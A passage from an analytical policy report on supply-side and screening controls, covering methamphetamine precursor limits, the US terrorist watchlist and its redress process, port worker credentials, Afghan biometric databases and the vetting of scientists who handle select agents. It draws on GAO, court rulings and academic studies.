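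The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests nearly returned to theirs within eighteen. The estimates rest mostly on changes over time, without a comparison group that escaped the shock, but the initial effect is fairly convincing because few other events could have tripled the price so suddenly. It shows that a shortage of ingredients can limit production when the government cuts supply at the source. Producers then adapted, as they did after each of several federal restrictions, by switching to sources that Congress had not yet regulated. By 2004 cold medicine from ordinary shops was an important source.

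### What the retail limits changed

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted retail sales, and the federal Act covered the rest. The different starting dates allowed Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, to compare states that had already acted with states that had not. Their basic model is

Yₛₜ = β × OTCₛₜ + αₛ + γₜ + εₛₜ

where Yₛₜ is an outcome, such as the number of laboratories police discovered, in state s and month t. OTCₛₜ is 0 before the restriction on over-the-counter sales and 1 afterwards. The term αₛ absorbs lasting differences between states, γₜ absorbs changes that affected every state in the same month, and εₛₜ is the remaining error. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of the law. A further version, which produced the main result, also lets each state follow its own straight-line trend.

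Before the laws, police found an average of 13.9 laboratories per state per month. The laws reduced that by about five, or 36 per cent. Dobkin and colleagues saw no downward trend in the year before each state acted, which supports the view that the laws caused the fall. The number of laboratories may have fallen by more than the number discovered, because some police forces used the logbooks to find them. If the number of laboratories halved while each became 10 per cent more likely to be discovered, discoveries would fall by only 45 per cent.

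Methamphetamine use did not fall detectably. The price stayed close to its average of $49 a gram, and purity, if anything, rose slightly. Neither positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients nor drug arrests changed significantly. The drug tests could miss a moderate reduction in use, because they detect use over the previous three to five days and halving the dose shortens that window by only 9 to 12 hours. The workplace data also ended in April 2006, too early to follow the last states for a full year.

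The market shares help explain why so little changed for users. In 2004 DEA estimated that domestic laboratories below the largest size supplied about 35 per cent of American consumption. Dobkin and colleagues estimated that domestic production capacity fell by 26 per cent. If these laboratories' output had fallen by that much, the country would have lost about 9 per cent of its supply, which importers could probably replace.

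D'Este, an economist at the University of Warwick, gives a more favourable estimate in a working paper that links the retail limits to lower crime. He estimates that a 10 per cent fall in laboratories is associated with 2 to 3 per cent less crime (an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.3). This estimate is hard to reconcile with 1995, when a far larger disruption left property and violent crime almost unchanged.

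### Electronic tracking and prescriptions compared

The retail limits lost much of their effect after 2007. Police reported more than 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004 (a count that includes seizures of dump sites, chemicals and glassware), about 7,000 in 2007 and more than 15,000 in 2010. Officials told GAO that the number rose mainly because a new way of making small batches needed less medicine and because groups of people had begun to buy the legal maximum each and pool it. Dobkin and colleagues' data on laboratories ended in March 2008, so their 36 per cent estimate covers the period before most of this rebound.

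Electronic tracking did not prevent it. In the three states that had used tracking longest, incidents rose to well above their 2007 levels.

| State | Tracking began | Incidents, 2004 | Incidents, 2007 | Incidents, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | June 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

The figures cannot show how many laboratories there would have been without tracking, and states with worsening problems may have been more eager to adopt it. They do show that limiting each person's purchases does not limit a group's total. Organisers recruited students, homeless people, the elderly and others to buy the medicine, and a box that cost $7 or less could resell for $30 to $100. False IDs made the problem worse. Tennessee police found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 of them over nine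 months, and the system had blocked only one of the ring's purchases. NPLEx can accurately count the purchases made under each identity, but these counts do not show how many identities belong to one person.

Oregon (in July 2006) and Mississippi (in July 2010) went further and required a prescription. GAO modelled Oregon's laboratory incidents, adjusting for factors such as police presence and distance from Mexico, and found that the rate fell by over 90 per cent after the rule took effect. Two earlier studies had found no effect, and GAO attributes the difference to its data and choice of model. There are good reasons to doubt the size of GAO's estimate, because Oregon's incidents had already fallen by nearly 63 per cent from their peak before the rule began, and from 2005 to 2011 they fell by 94 per cent in neighbouring Washington, which did not require a prescription.

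Mississippi's incidents fell by 66 per cent from their peak, to about 321 in 2011, but they also fell by more than half in every neighbouring state except Tennessee. Part of the drop may reflect less reporting, because the DEA's money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of 2011 and police then had less reason to report them. Missouri offers a more useful comparison, because only some of its towns and counties required prescriptions. From 2010 to 2011, incidents rose by nearly 7 per cent across the state but fell by almost half in the south-eastern area, where most communities had the rule.

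Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker used the synthetic control method and also concluded that prescription rules can reduce the number of small laboratories. They found no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

In every remaining Oregon incident where police could trace the medicine, it had come from another state. This suggests that the prescription rule cut off local supply but did not stop people from buying the medicine in other states. NPLEx recorded more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states by people with Mississippi IDs, although many of these buyers may have been treating colds. Arkansas and Alabama later made it harder for such customers to buy without a prescription.

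### Production moves abroad

The larger displacement was to Mexico. The DEA's 2004 estimate, based on seizures, was that 53 per cent of American methamphetamine probably came from Mexico. By 2013 it attributed about 80 per cent to Mexican trafficking organisations, which ran large laboratories in both Mexico and California. A later DEA assessment stated that "nearly all" the methamphetamine sold in the United States comes from Mexico, according to NewsNation's *DEA: Cartels now growing coca in Mexico*. These estimates use different definitions, but they all attribute most of the supply to Mexico or Mexican organisations. The US drug strategy of May 2026 still names Mexico as a source country, according to Mexico Daily Post's *Trump’s land-based drug war intensifies at the border with Mexico* (2026).

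The retail limits were only one cause of this shift. DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2019) reported that laboratory seizures had reached their lowest level in 15 years and credited the 2005 Act with reducing domestic production. It added that American producers could not match the quantity or quality of cheaper methamphetamine, so imports might have displaced many of them even without logbooks. An American pharmacy's records cannot restrict a producer who doesn't shop there, just as an AI company's account checks cannot restrict someone who runs an open-weight model. Users can still get the drug, and in July 2025 DEA warned of a surge in its use, according to *DEA chief says meth surge 'frightens' him* (Barr and Levine, 2025).

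### Fewer laboratories, at a cost to patients

The retail limits had little measurable success in reducing methamphetamine use, but the early results were good for reducing the harm that laboratories did to the people around them. That harm was severe. Police reports from 2002 to 2011 recorded more than 21,000 children affected by laboratories. In 2009, a 20-month-old boy in Kentucky died after swallowing a caustic liquid left over from making the drug. Tennessee took 1,625 children from homes with laboratories between 2007 and 2011 and spent about $70.1 million on their foster care. Treatment for each of two burn patients cost more than $2 million. Decontaminating an average property cost about $50,000, which its owner had to pay.

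Preventing a laboratory from opening avoids these risks, even if its customers switch to imports. In Oregon, annual cleanup costs fell from almost $980,000 in 2002 to about $43,000 in 2011, although much of the decline came before the prescription rule. Officials there told GAO that they had not removed a child from a home with an active laboratory since 2007. These gains are limited to the United States, and none of these studies includes the fires and toxic waste that production in Mexico presumably also causes.

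The 2005 Act burdens everyone who buys the medicine. Most buyers have to wait at the counter and have their purchase recorded in a database that police can search. An adult who takes the usual maximum of 240 milligrams a day uses 7.2 grams in 30 days, so the federal limit lets a buyer supply one person with constant allergies but not two.

A prescription rule is a much greater burden on patients, especially those without insurance. In Mississippi, sales and prescriptions together fell by roughly three-quarters, from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Some of the lost sales had probably supplied laboratories, but nobody knows how many. Sales of phenylephrine, the main unrestricted substitute, also fell by about 4 per cent over the same period, so patients did not simply switch to it. Those who did may have gained little, because advisers to the Food and Drug Administration concluded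 in 2023 that phenylephrine does not work as an oral decongestant at the standard dose.

Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013) reports that a study backed by CHPA, the manufacturers' trade association, predicted that a national prescription rule would cut pseudoephedrine use by 83 per cent and lead about 60 million people not to seek treatment for colds or allergies. CHPA had an obvious interest in a high figure, but the drop in sales in Mississippi was nearly as large. However, GAO heard of few complaints from patients in Oregon or Mississippi, where many could get a prescription by telephone, though no one had surveyed those who went without the medicine.

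Mississippi repealed its prescription rule in 2021, according to CHPA's *NPLEx (National Precursor Log Exchange)*, and returned to identification and quantity limits. By then imports dominated the market, so the rule could prevent far fewer laboratories than in 2010, while patients still needed a prescription for the cold medicines it covered. In *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, Blemings and Cunningham (2024) similarly judge that precursor controls in general were probably cost-effective at first, but less so as producers adjusted.

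## The US terrorist watchlist and biometric cards for port workers

The US government keeps a central list of people it suspects of terrorism, and officials consult it at airports, borders, ports and traffic stops. Unlike pharmacy logs, which limit what any customer can buy, the watchlist singles out individuals, who need not have a criminal conviction. The consequences of a match depend on where it happens. A listed person may be unable to board an aircraft but can usually still buy a gun.

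Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal agencies kept separate lists and shared them poorly. The aviation regulator had 12 people on its no-fly list and did not know about the State Department's list of suspected terrorists, according to *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a December 2023 report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In 2003 President George W. Bush ordered agencies to merge their lists at a new office under the FBI, now called the Threat Screening Center.

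### How someone gets on the list

Intelligence agencies, police agencies and US embassies nominate people for the watchlist. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (August 2025) describes how these nominations are handled. If the suspected link is to international terrorism, the National Counterterrorism Center stores the evidence in a classified database and sends the person's details to the Threat Screening Center. The FBI handles purely domestic cases. The Threat Screening Center then accepts or rejects the nomination. Its records hold names, birth dates, fingerprints, photographs and iris scans but not the evidence, so an officer who gets a match cannot tell from the record what the person supposedly did.

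Most nominations must meet a standard called reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts, and rational inferences from them, that suggest the person has engaged in terrorism, is engaging in it or intends to. A hunch is not enough, and race, religion or protected speech cannot be the only ground. But the agency doesn't have to show that its suspicion is more likely true than false. The standard has no official percentage, but if the agency hypothetically listed 100 people who each had a 30 per cent chance of being terrorists, about 70 would be innocent even though it had judged every case correctly. Because the standard is lower than in a criminal trial, someone can stay on the list after an acquittal.

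GAO sets out the parts of the list, which differ in their criteria and effects.

| Part of the list | Who is on it | Possible effect on Americans |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the suspicion standard and threaten an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad, or who threaten other violent terrorism and are capable of it | No flights to, from, within or over the United States |
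| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and further criteria that the government keeps secret | Fuller airport searches, perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard but not the Selectee criteria | May be the same as for the Selectee List |
| Other suspects | People who meet the standard but not the No Fly or Selectee criteria | Permanent residents may be refused entry or citizenship |
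| Exceptions | People below the standard who have a connection to a suspect | Loss of faster airport screening, extra immigration checks |

The watchlist grew from about 150,000 records in April 2004 to 1.8 million in November 2022, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. One person can have several records. Fewer than 7,000 of the records concerned American citizens or permanent residents. The Threat Screening Center does not publish the number of people listed, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* cites media reports of about 2 million at the end of 2023. In 2025 officials added more than 85,000 identities to the database that feeds the list, according to Fox News' *US blocks 10K narcoterrorists as terror watchlist swells by 85K in 2025*. The No Fly List is far smaller. Senator Dianne Feinstein put it at 81,000 people in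 2016, and the government does not publish a current figure.

### Matching passengers

Airlines themselves used to check passengers against the government's lists, often using little more than a name. In 2005 about 30,000 people complained that airline software had matched them to a listed name. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, has since taken over the matching through a programme called Secure Flight.

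The airline collects each passenger's full name, date of birth and sex, and sends them to TSA, normally up to three days before departure. TSA compares them with the No Fly List and both selectee lists. If nothing matches, the airline can issue a boarding pass. A passenger on a selectee list can fly after a more thorough search. If a passenger appears to match the No Fly List, the airline must withhold the boarding pass while TSA compares more details. If TSA confirms the match, the passenger cannot board the flight. Travellers whom officers have confused with someone else can obtain a redress number and enter it when they book, so that TSA can tell the two people apart.

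Checking birth dates as well as names prevents many false matches like the one involving Sergio Ramirez at the car dealership, but not all of them. Names from other alphabets have several English spellings, and each extra spelling on the list makes a false match more likely. Most Sikh men share one last name, and most Sikh women share another. In the past, airport staff stopped people, including Representative John Lewis and some babies, because their details resembled a listed person's.

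Nobody has published an error rate for the whole system. In 2014 GAO found that TSA lacked timely and reliable information on Secure Flight's matching errors. Complaints are a poor measure of errors, because travellers can rarely tell why an officer has pulled them aside. The Senate committee's staff counted at least 22 possible reasons, including random selection, customs checks and an officer's own judgement.

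Inspectors general have measured the quality of the watchlist's records. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 105 records that had already been through a quality review and found errors or inconsistencies in 38 per cent. This is not a rate of wrongful listing, because many such errors would not change a decision at an airport. A 2009 audit of FBI nominations found that in 15 per cent of the terrorism investigations sampled, the FBI had failed to nominate a subject whom its own policy required it to nominate. In 72 per cent of the closed cases reviewed, it had been late in removing people. Both audits are old, and the FBI changed its procedures afterwards. In December 2023 the committee's chairman, Peters, asked inspectors general to examine the watchlist together, led by the Justice Department's inspector general.

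### The attempted bombing of December 2009

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, boarded a Northwest Airlines flight from Amsterdam to Detroit with explosives in his underwear. The device caught fire but did not explode, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

About five weeks earlier, Abdulmutallab's father had warned officials at the US embassy in Nigeria that his son had fallen under the influence of extremists and might be in Yemen. The embassy passed this on, and the National Counterterrorism Center opened a record on Abdulmutallab in its classified database. Staff there judged that the father's report alone did not meet the standard for the watchlist. Other intelligence reports indicated that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack and had recruited a Nigerian, but no analyst connected them with the father's warning. Because of a spelling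 mistake, the State Department also initially failed to notice that Abdulmutallab held a valid US visa.

Matching technology could not have helped at the airport, because his name was on none of the lists that staff used to screen passengers. Being on the main watchlist might not have stopped him from boarding either, because officials would also have had to decide that he met the stricter No Fly criteria. A place on a selectee list would have led only to a more thorough search. American border officers spotted the information about him while he was in the air with the bomb, and they planned to question him after he landed.

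The government responded by making it easier to list people. New guidance let officials rely on a single source if they considered it credible, and nominations increased. The No Fly List grew from about 10,000 names in 2011 to 21,000 in 2012 and 47,000 in 2013, partly because it had begun to include people who threatened targets other than aircraft.

A lower bar would probably have put Abdulmutallab on the watchlist, but it would also give more weight to false tips. In January 2026 Senate Republicans alleged that the FBI had listed Christine Crowder, a Catholic school teacher, after an anonymous tip linking her to the events of 6 January 2021 in Washington. The Washington Examiner's *FBI put Catholic school teacher on terrorist watch list after unverified tip* (2026) reports that agents watched her for more than two years. The account comes from one party's investigation of its opponents'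 administration, though it draws on FBI documents. A named father's warning about his own son is much better evidence than an anonymous tip. But an official judging thousands of warnings will sometimes confuse the two, especially if his superiors would blame him more for missing a bomber than for wrongly listing a teacher.

It is hard to say how many attacks the list has prevented. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee observes that no terrorist has brought down an American aircraft since the government expanded its screening. But airlines also reinforced cockpit doors over the same period, and TSA introduced better explosive detectors, so the list is not the only reason. The record also leaves out any attackers who chose another target because they expected to be refused a flight.

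### Getting off the list

The government normally refuses to say whether someone is on the watchlist, because the answer could alert a suspect or expose a source. This secrecy also hides mistakes. Police arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, at San Francisco airport in January 2005. An FBI agent had misunderstood a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put her on the No Fly List. She learned of the error only through a lawsuit, which reached trial in December 2013.

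In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen Americans challenged the system for appealing against placement on the No Fly List. They had applied to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program after airlines refused to let them board, but the government would neither confirm that they were on the list nor give reasons. A federal judge in Oregon held that this violated their right to due process, because the ban on flying seriously restricted their lives and they could not correct an error without knowing the allegations. The government then told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list.

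In 2015 the government introduced a procedure for Americans whom airlines have refused to carry. They can now learn whether they are on the No Fly List and, where the government considers it safe, some of the reasons. They can reply with evidence, and the head of TSA decides whether to keep them on the list, remove them or send the case back to the Threat Screening Center. A federal appeals court upheld this procedure in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019) and accepted reasonable suspicion as a sufficient standard. People on other parts of the watchlist still don't learn their status.

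GAO analysed about 20,000 complaints that Americans sent to the redress programme between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 involved the watchlist.

| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| No change | 171 (59%) |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 (31%) |
| Never listed, but confused with a listed person | 21 (7%) |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 (3%) |

Apart from the 21 cases of mistaken identity, 268 complainants were on the list, and the government removed or downgraded 97 of them (36 per cent). That share can't be taken as the error rate for the whole list, because people with weak cases against them may be more likely to complain, and some removals reflect changed circumstances rather than an original mistake. Still, it suggests that many other entries would be removed or downgraded if reviewed. Most people on the list will never ask for a review because they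 don't know they are on it.

Few people used the later stages. Nine asked why they were on the No Fly List, and eight of those cases were still open at the end of the period. The one person who appealed to the head of TSA stayed on the list.

*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) concerned whether the government can end a lawsuit over the No Fly List by taking the plaintiff off the list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents in Sudan had told him he was on the list and offered to remove him if he became an informant. He refused. He also alleged that the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned and tortured him at the FBI's request. The government removed him from the list in 2016, during the lawsuit, and promised not to put him back on the basis of the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit continue because that promise did not rule out listing him again for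 the same kind of conduct. The ruling makes it harder for the government to avoid judicial review, but the court did not decide whether the FBI had listed him lawfully. In March 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) made 24 recommendations to seven agencies to improve how people are nominated to the watchlist and how they can seek redress.

### The same list at other gates

Background checks on gun buyers also search the watchlist, but a match does not bar the sale. It alerts the FBI, which can delay the sale for a few days while it looks for a legal ground to refuse. GAO counted 2,477 checks on listed people who sought guns or explosives between February 2004 and the end of 2015. The buyer passed in 2,265 of them, or 91 per cent. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a criminal conviction.

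After the San Bernardino shooting in December 2015, the Senate rejected a proposal to let the government block gun sales to people on the terrorist watchlist. Opponents objected to removing a constitutional right on the basis of a secret suspicion. Such a law would not have stopped Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, from buying his guns. The FBI put him on the watchlist in 2013 while it investigated him and removed him in 2014 when it closed the case without charges, two years before he bought them. Keeping everyone on the list after an investigation would have covered him, but also all the people whom investigators had rightly cleared.

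Local police query the watchlist during routine encounters such as traffic stops, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026). The FBI tells them to approach a listed person with caution, contact the Threat Screening Center and not reveal the match. These checks help to collect information about suspects' movements and to protect officers. This use requires wide distribution of the list. In 2019 the FBI reported sharing part of it with more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies and about 533 private organisations, including security forces at hospitals and colleges. In January 2023 a hacker found a 2019 copy of the No Fly List on a regional airline's unprotected server. Later that year TSA finalised a way for airports and airlines to get matching results without receiving the list.

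Border figures show how a change of definition can make a list seem more effective. Officers at ports of entry on the Mexican border recorded 52 encounters with listed people in the 2024 fiscal year. The total rose to 3,704 in 2025, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Orden ejecutiva de Trump convierte a cárteles mexicanos y pandillas latinoamericanas* (2026). It reached 11,283 in the first eleven months of fiscal 2026, according to The Western Journal's *Terror Encounters at Border Are Up 21,600 Percent Since Trump Restored Order* (2026). In February 2025 the State Department had designated eight cartels and gangs as terrorist organisations, so suspected members began to count as terrorists. Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, also attributes the rise to these designations. Encounters between the official crossings, where the Border Patrol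 operates, stayed close to their earlier level, at 105.

Many of the people in the new figures may have crossed the border before without appearing in the statistics. Listing them may help to keep dangerous criminals out, but we cannot infer the number of would-be bombers from the 200-fold increase. Officials also told Fox News that intelligence had been used to deny more than 10,000 cartel and gang members entry to the country in 2025. That total includes arrests, deportations, visa revocations and investigations, so officers did not necessarily turn back 10,000 people at the border.

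The definition may also be widening at home. In 2025 a White House memorandum directed security agencies towards threats that included "anti-capitalism" and "extremism on migration", according to Reason's *Minority Report* (2026). Reason also obtained a March 2026 FBI request for AI software to help run the watchlist, and interprets it as a plan to predict who might be a terrorist. But the requirement it quotes is for software that predicts where federal databases hold more relevant information. Such a tool could still lengthen the list by finding connections that a human analyst would have missed or dismissed.

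The government no longer checks chemical plant staff against the watchlist. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals had to send the government the names of employees and visitors with access to sensitive areas. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme, compared about 9,000 names a month with the watchlist. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023 and had not restored it two years later. Plants can still check identities and criminal records, but they cannot search the watchlist themselves, so a plant could unknowingly hire a listed suspect who has no criminal record.

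### The port worker card

American ports use an allow list. Anyone who wants to enter a secure area without an escort must hold a Transportation Worker Identification Credential, which Congress required after the 2001 attacks. More than two million people have one, including dockers, sailors and lorry drivers.

An applicant brings identity and immigration documents to an enrolment centre, has a photograph taken and gives fingerprints. TSA uses the fingerprints to search criminal records, and checks immigration status and the watchlist. A conviction for espionage, terrorism or murder can disqualify someone for life. Many other serious crimes disqualify an applicant only if the conviction came in the past seven years or the person left prison in the past five. An applicant can appeal against a mistake or, for many offences, ask for a waiver. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental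 Affairs Committee, the check may also bring up people in the "exceptions" part of the watchlist, who fall below the suspicion standard.

The card lasts five years and has a chip that stores the holder's fingerprint data. An electronic reader can confirm that the card is genuine, check whether TSA has cancelled it and compare the holder's fingerprint with the data on the chip. A guard who only looks at the card can check the photograph and expiry date, but a cancelled card looks the same as a valid one. If TSA learns that a worker has become dangerous, cancelling his card may therefore have no effect at a gate with neither a reader nor an up-to-date list of cancelled cards.

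Most ports rely on guards to check the cards. In 2016 the Coast Guard issued a rule requiring electronic checks at the highest-risk sites, but it postponed the rule for several kinds of facility that handle dangerous cargo in bulk, first to 2023 and then to 2026. GAO reported in 2011 that its investigators had entered secure areas of several ports during covert tests, despite the card requirement.

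Congress ordered an independent assessment of the card and in 2018 delayed the reader rule until it received the results. RAND carried out the assessment and published it in 2020. Of the port attacks it considered, RAND found the card most useful against those by a known or suspected terrorist who needs regular insider access, for example to learn a site's routines or tamper with equipment over time. Background vetting can keep such a person out of the job. It offers much less protection against someone with no record, who can obtain a card under his own name, and almost none against an attacker who comes by water or forces his way through the gate.

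The card also has benefits that don't depend on catching terrorists. A driver who visits ten ports needs one background check instead of ten, and each port can trust that someone has verified his identity. But the card shows only that he passed the vetting, so the port still has to decide whether he has a reason to be there that day.

RAND was more doubtful about readers. Much of the card's value comes from the vetting, which a port gets without buying any equipment. The extra benefit of a reader is limited to cases in which a guard would accept a forged, borrowed or cancelled card. Because attacks on ports are so rare, analysts cannot estimate this benefit directly. They can calculate how many attacks readers would have to prevent to pay for themselves:

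attacks prevented per year to break even = annual cost ÷ loss from one attack

If card readers cost $30 million a year and an attack cost $3 billion (both figures are invented), the readers would have to prevent one attack every 100 years to break even. An attack counts as prevented only if guards would have missed it, the readers would have stopped it, and the attacker would not have carried it out some other way. If only one planned attack in 20 met all three conditions, terrorists would have to plan an attack every five years for the readers to break even.

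### Biometric registers in Afghanistan

During the war in Afghanistan, American forces and the Afghan government collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from a large part of the population. They used these records to identify bomb-makers and to vet police and army recruits, who sometimes turned their weapons on coalition troops. A fingerprint match could show that a recruit had handled a bomb or had enlisted before under another name.

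A related system, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, was meant to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. It held about half a million records, according to an August 2021 investigation by MIT Technology Review. Each had about 40 fields, including the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for the recruit. These details helped officials confirm that a soldier was real, but they would also help an enemy find him or his family.

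When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of the ministries that ran these systems and captured some of the portable devices American troops had used to scan people. The main American military database was outside the country, so the Afghan government's records probably posed the greater danger. Human Rights Watch reported in March 2022 that the Taliban had detained a former military commander and scanned his fingerprints and irises, apparently to check his identity. It is unclear how many people the Taliban found this way, because they could also use paper files, informants and neighbours.

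In 2022 members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought several of the devices second-hand online. One contained the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

An Afghan soldier could not replace his irises the way he could replace a leaked password. Designers can reduce the risk from leaks by keeping less data in one place. For example, a card reader at an American port can compare a worker's finger with the data on his own card, so a thief who steals the reader doesn't get everyone's fingerprints. But TSA's enrolment records still need protection, and searching for people who enrol twice requires a central database. Afghanistan's payroll system had no policy for deleting its records, according to MIT Technology Review, so the data that had proved soldiers' loyalty to the government was still there after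 that government fell.

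## Vetting scientists who handle dangerous pathogens

American scientists need government approval to work with anthrax, Ebola virus or dozens of other dangerous organisms and toxins, known as select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which lists approved laboratories and people, and the organisms each laboratory may hold. Like the port worker card, the program is an allow list, but it covers about 9,000 people, while the card covers more than two million.

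In 1995 an Ohio laboratory technician, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by post. Prosecutors could convict him only of fraud, because private possession of the bacteria was legal. In 1996 Congress created the programme by telling the health department to list dangerous organisms and regulate their transfer between laboratories, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts. After the anthrax letters of 2001, two further laws extended it to restrict who could possess or handle the organisms.

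### From application to approval

The laboratory first submits an application naming the organisms it wants, the people who will handle them, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Government inspectors then visit. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, a certificate covers one location, specified organisms and specified activities, and lasts at most three years. The laboratory must also appoint a "responsible official", who must be physically present to enforce the rules. Approval can be slow. Of the 15 new applications under review in 2024, two dated from 2019.

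The laboratory must next determine that each scientist has a legitimate need to handle the organisms, according to the statute as reproduced by FindLaw. The scientist then sends personal details and fingerprints to the FBI for a "security risk assessment", which consists of an electronic records check for a criminal history, links to terrorism and anything else that legally bars access. The FBI reports the result to the programme, which approves or refuses access.

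The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines nine kinds of "restricted person", whom the Federal Select Agent Program must refuse. The programme reported how many people the FBI placed in each category in 2024.

| Restricted person | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Unlawfully in the United States | 7 |
| Convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful drug user | 3 |
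| Under indictment for such a crime | 1 |
| Subject to certain mental health rulings, or committed to a mental institution | 1 |
| Fugitive from justice | 0 |
| Dishonourably discharged from the armed forces | 0 |
| National of a state that the US says supports terrorism (unless a permanent resident), or agent of its government | 0 |
| Member or agent of a terrorist organisation | 0 |

Most of these categories also appear in the law on gun buyers. But a domestic violence restraining order, which can bar someone from buying a gun, does not automatically bar them from working with anthrax. Officials may also refuse scientists even if no category excludes them, when a federal agency reasonably suspects them of terrorism or of working for a foreign power, or when officials consider their exclusion necessary for public health and safety.

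Under the regulations, a person has access to an organism if they handle it or could get hold of it. A cleaner without approval therefore needs an approved escort to enter a laboratory where they could get hold of one. Approved staff may not share keycards or passwords. Their approval lasts up to three years, after which they need a new assessment.

Stricter rules apply to Tier 1 agents, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and plague, which officials consider the most suitable for deliberate misuse and mass casualties. The institution must assess a scientist's suitability before he can handle one, and keep monitoring him afterwards. It also trains staff to report problems that could make them or their colleagues unsafe. Anyone with unescorted access to smallpox virus needs a Top Secret clearance. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions had permission to hold Tier 1 agents.

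### How few people the check refuses

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals and repeat approvals for people who work at several institutions. The 18 refusals amount to about one for every 234 approvals. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost. The annual number of restricted persons had ranged from 10 to 30 since 2015.

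A low refusal rate has several possible explanations, and the figures are not enough to tell which is correct. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, took it as evidence that institutions screen their staff very effectively before the FBI sees them. Another possibility is that people who expect a refusal never apply. The rate would also be just as low if the few dangerous applicants had clean records.

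Laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases in 2024. Eight of the losses resulted from poor record-keeping, such as failing to log material that staff had used or destroyed, and the laboratory later recovered the material in the ninth. The absence of reported thefts is only modestly reassuring, because most select agents are living organisms that scientists can grow from a small sample. This makes an inventory of vials a much less reliable control than an inventory of uranium.

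A release usually means an accident such as a spill, a needle injury or a bite from an infected animal. Nobody fell ill from the 2024 releases, but 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment, 876 of whom worked at places that had never registered with the programme. Many of these places are ordinary diagnostic laboratories that discover a select agent in a patient's sample, and an allow list of scientists cannot stop such samples from arriving. The law exempts these laboratories from registration if they report the organism and destroy or transfer it, normally within seven days.

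Since the programme began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died from select agent work in a registered laboratory, and no one in the general public is known to have fallen ill from it. Some workers have become infected, including one at Texas A&M University in 2006, whose illness the university failed to report until the following year. The record is good, but attacks with laboratory pathogens were also extremely rare before 2003, so it is of little use in estimating how many attacks the vetting has prevented.

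### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI's early inquiries centred on Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher. Louisiana State University dismissed him after the Justice Department barred him from working on projects funded by the department. He had nothing to do with the letters, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him about $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit.

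By then investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges. In February 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

Genetics was central to the case against Ivins. The mailed spores were of the Ames strain, and a small fraction of them had unusual mutations. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain from laboratories and tested them for four of these mutations. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced all eight to a flask in Ivins's care. More than 100 people had had access to the flask or material from it. To single out Ivins, investigators relied on other evidence, including the late nights he spent alone in the laboratory before each mailing and a sample he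 submitted that they considered deliberately misleading.

In February 2011 a committee of the National Academies reviewed the science at the FBI's request. It found the genetic results consistent with the flask as the source, but said the Justice Department had overstated the link. The same mutations could have arisen separately in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not fully explored. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not assess the rest of the case or Ivins's guilt, and no court has done so. He is the most likely culprit anyone has publicly named, but the case against him is circumstantial.

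This uncertainty matters less for access control than for Ivins's reputation. The Ames strain was uncommon outside research laboratories, so even if Ivins was innocent, the sender probably had laboratory access or obtained the spores from someone who did.

A panel of behavioural experts, led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, examined Ivins's sealed psychiatric records with a federal court's permission. Its report, released in March 2011, described serious psychological problems that began before the Army hired him in 1980. He had stalked women and broken into sorority houses. The panel judged that the Army would have denied him a security clearance if it had known his history, and that officials could have found it in his medical records.

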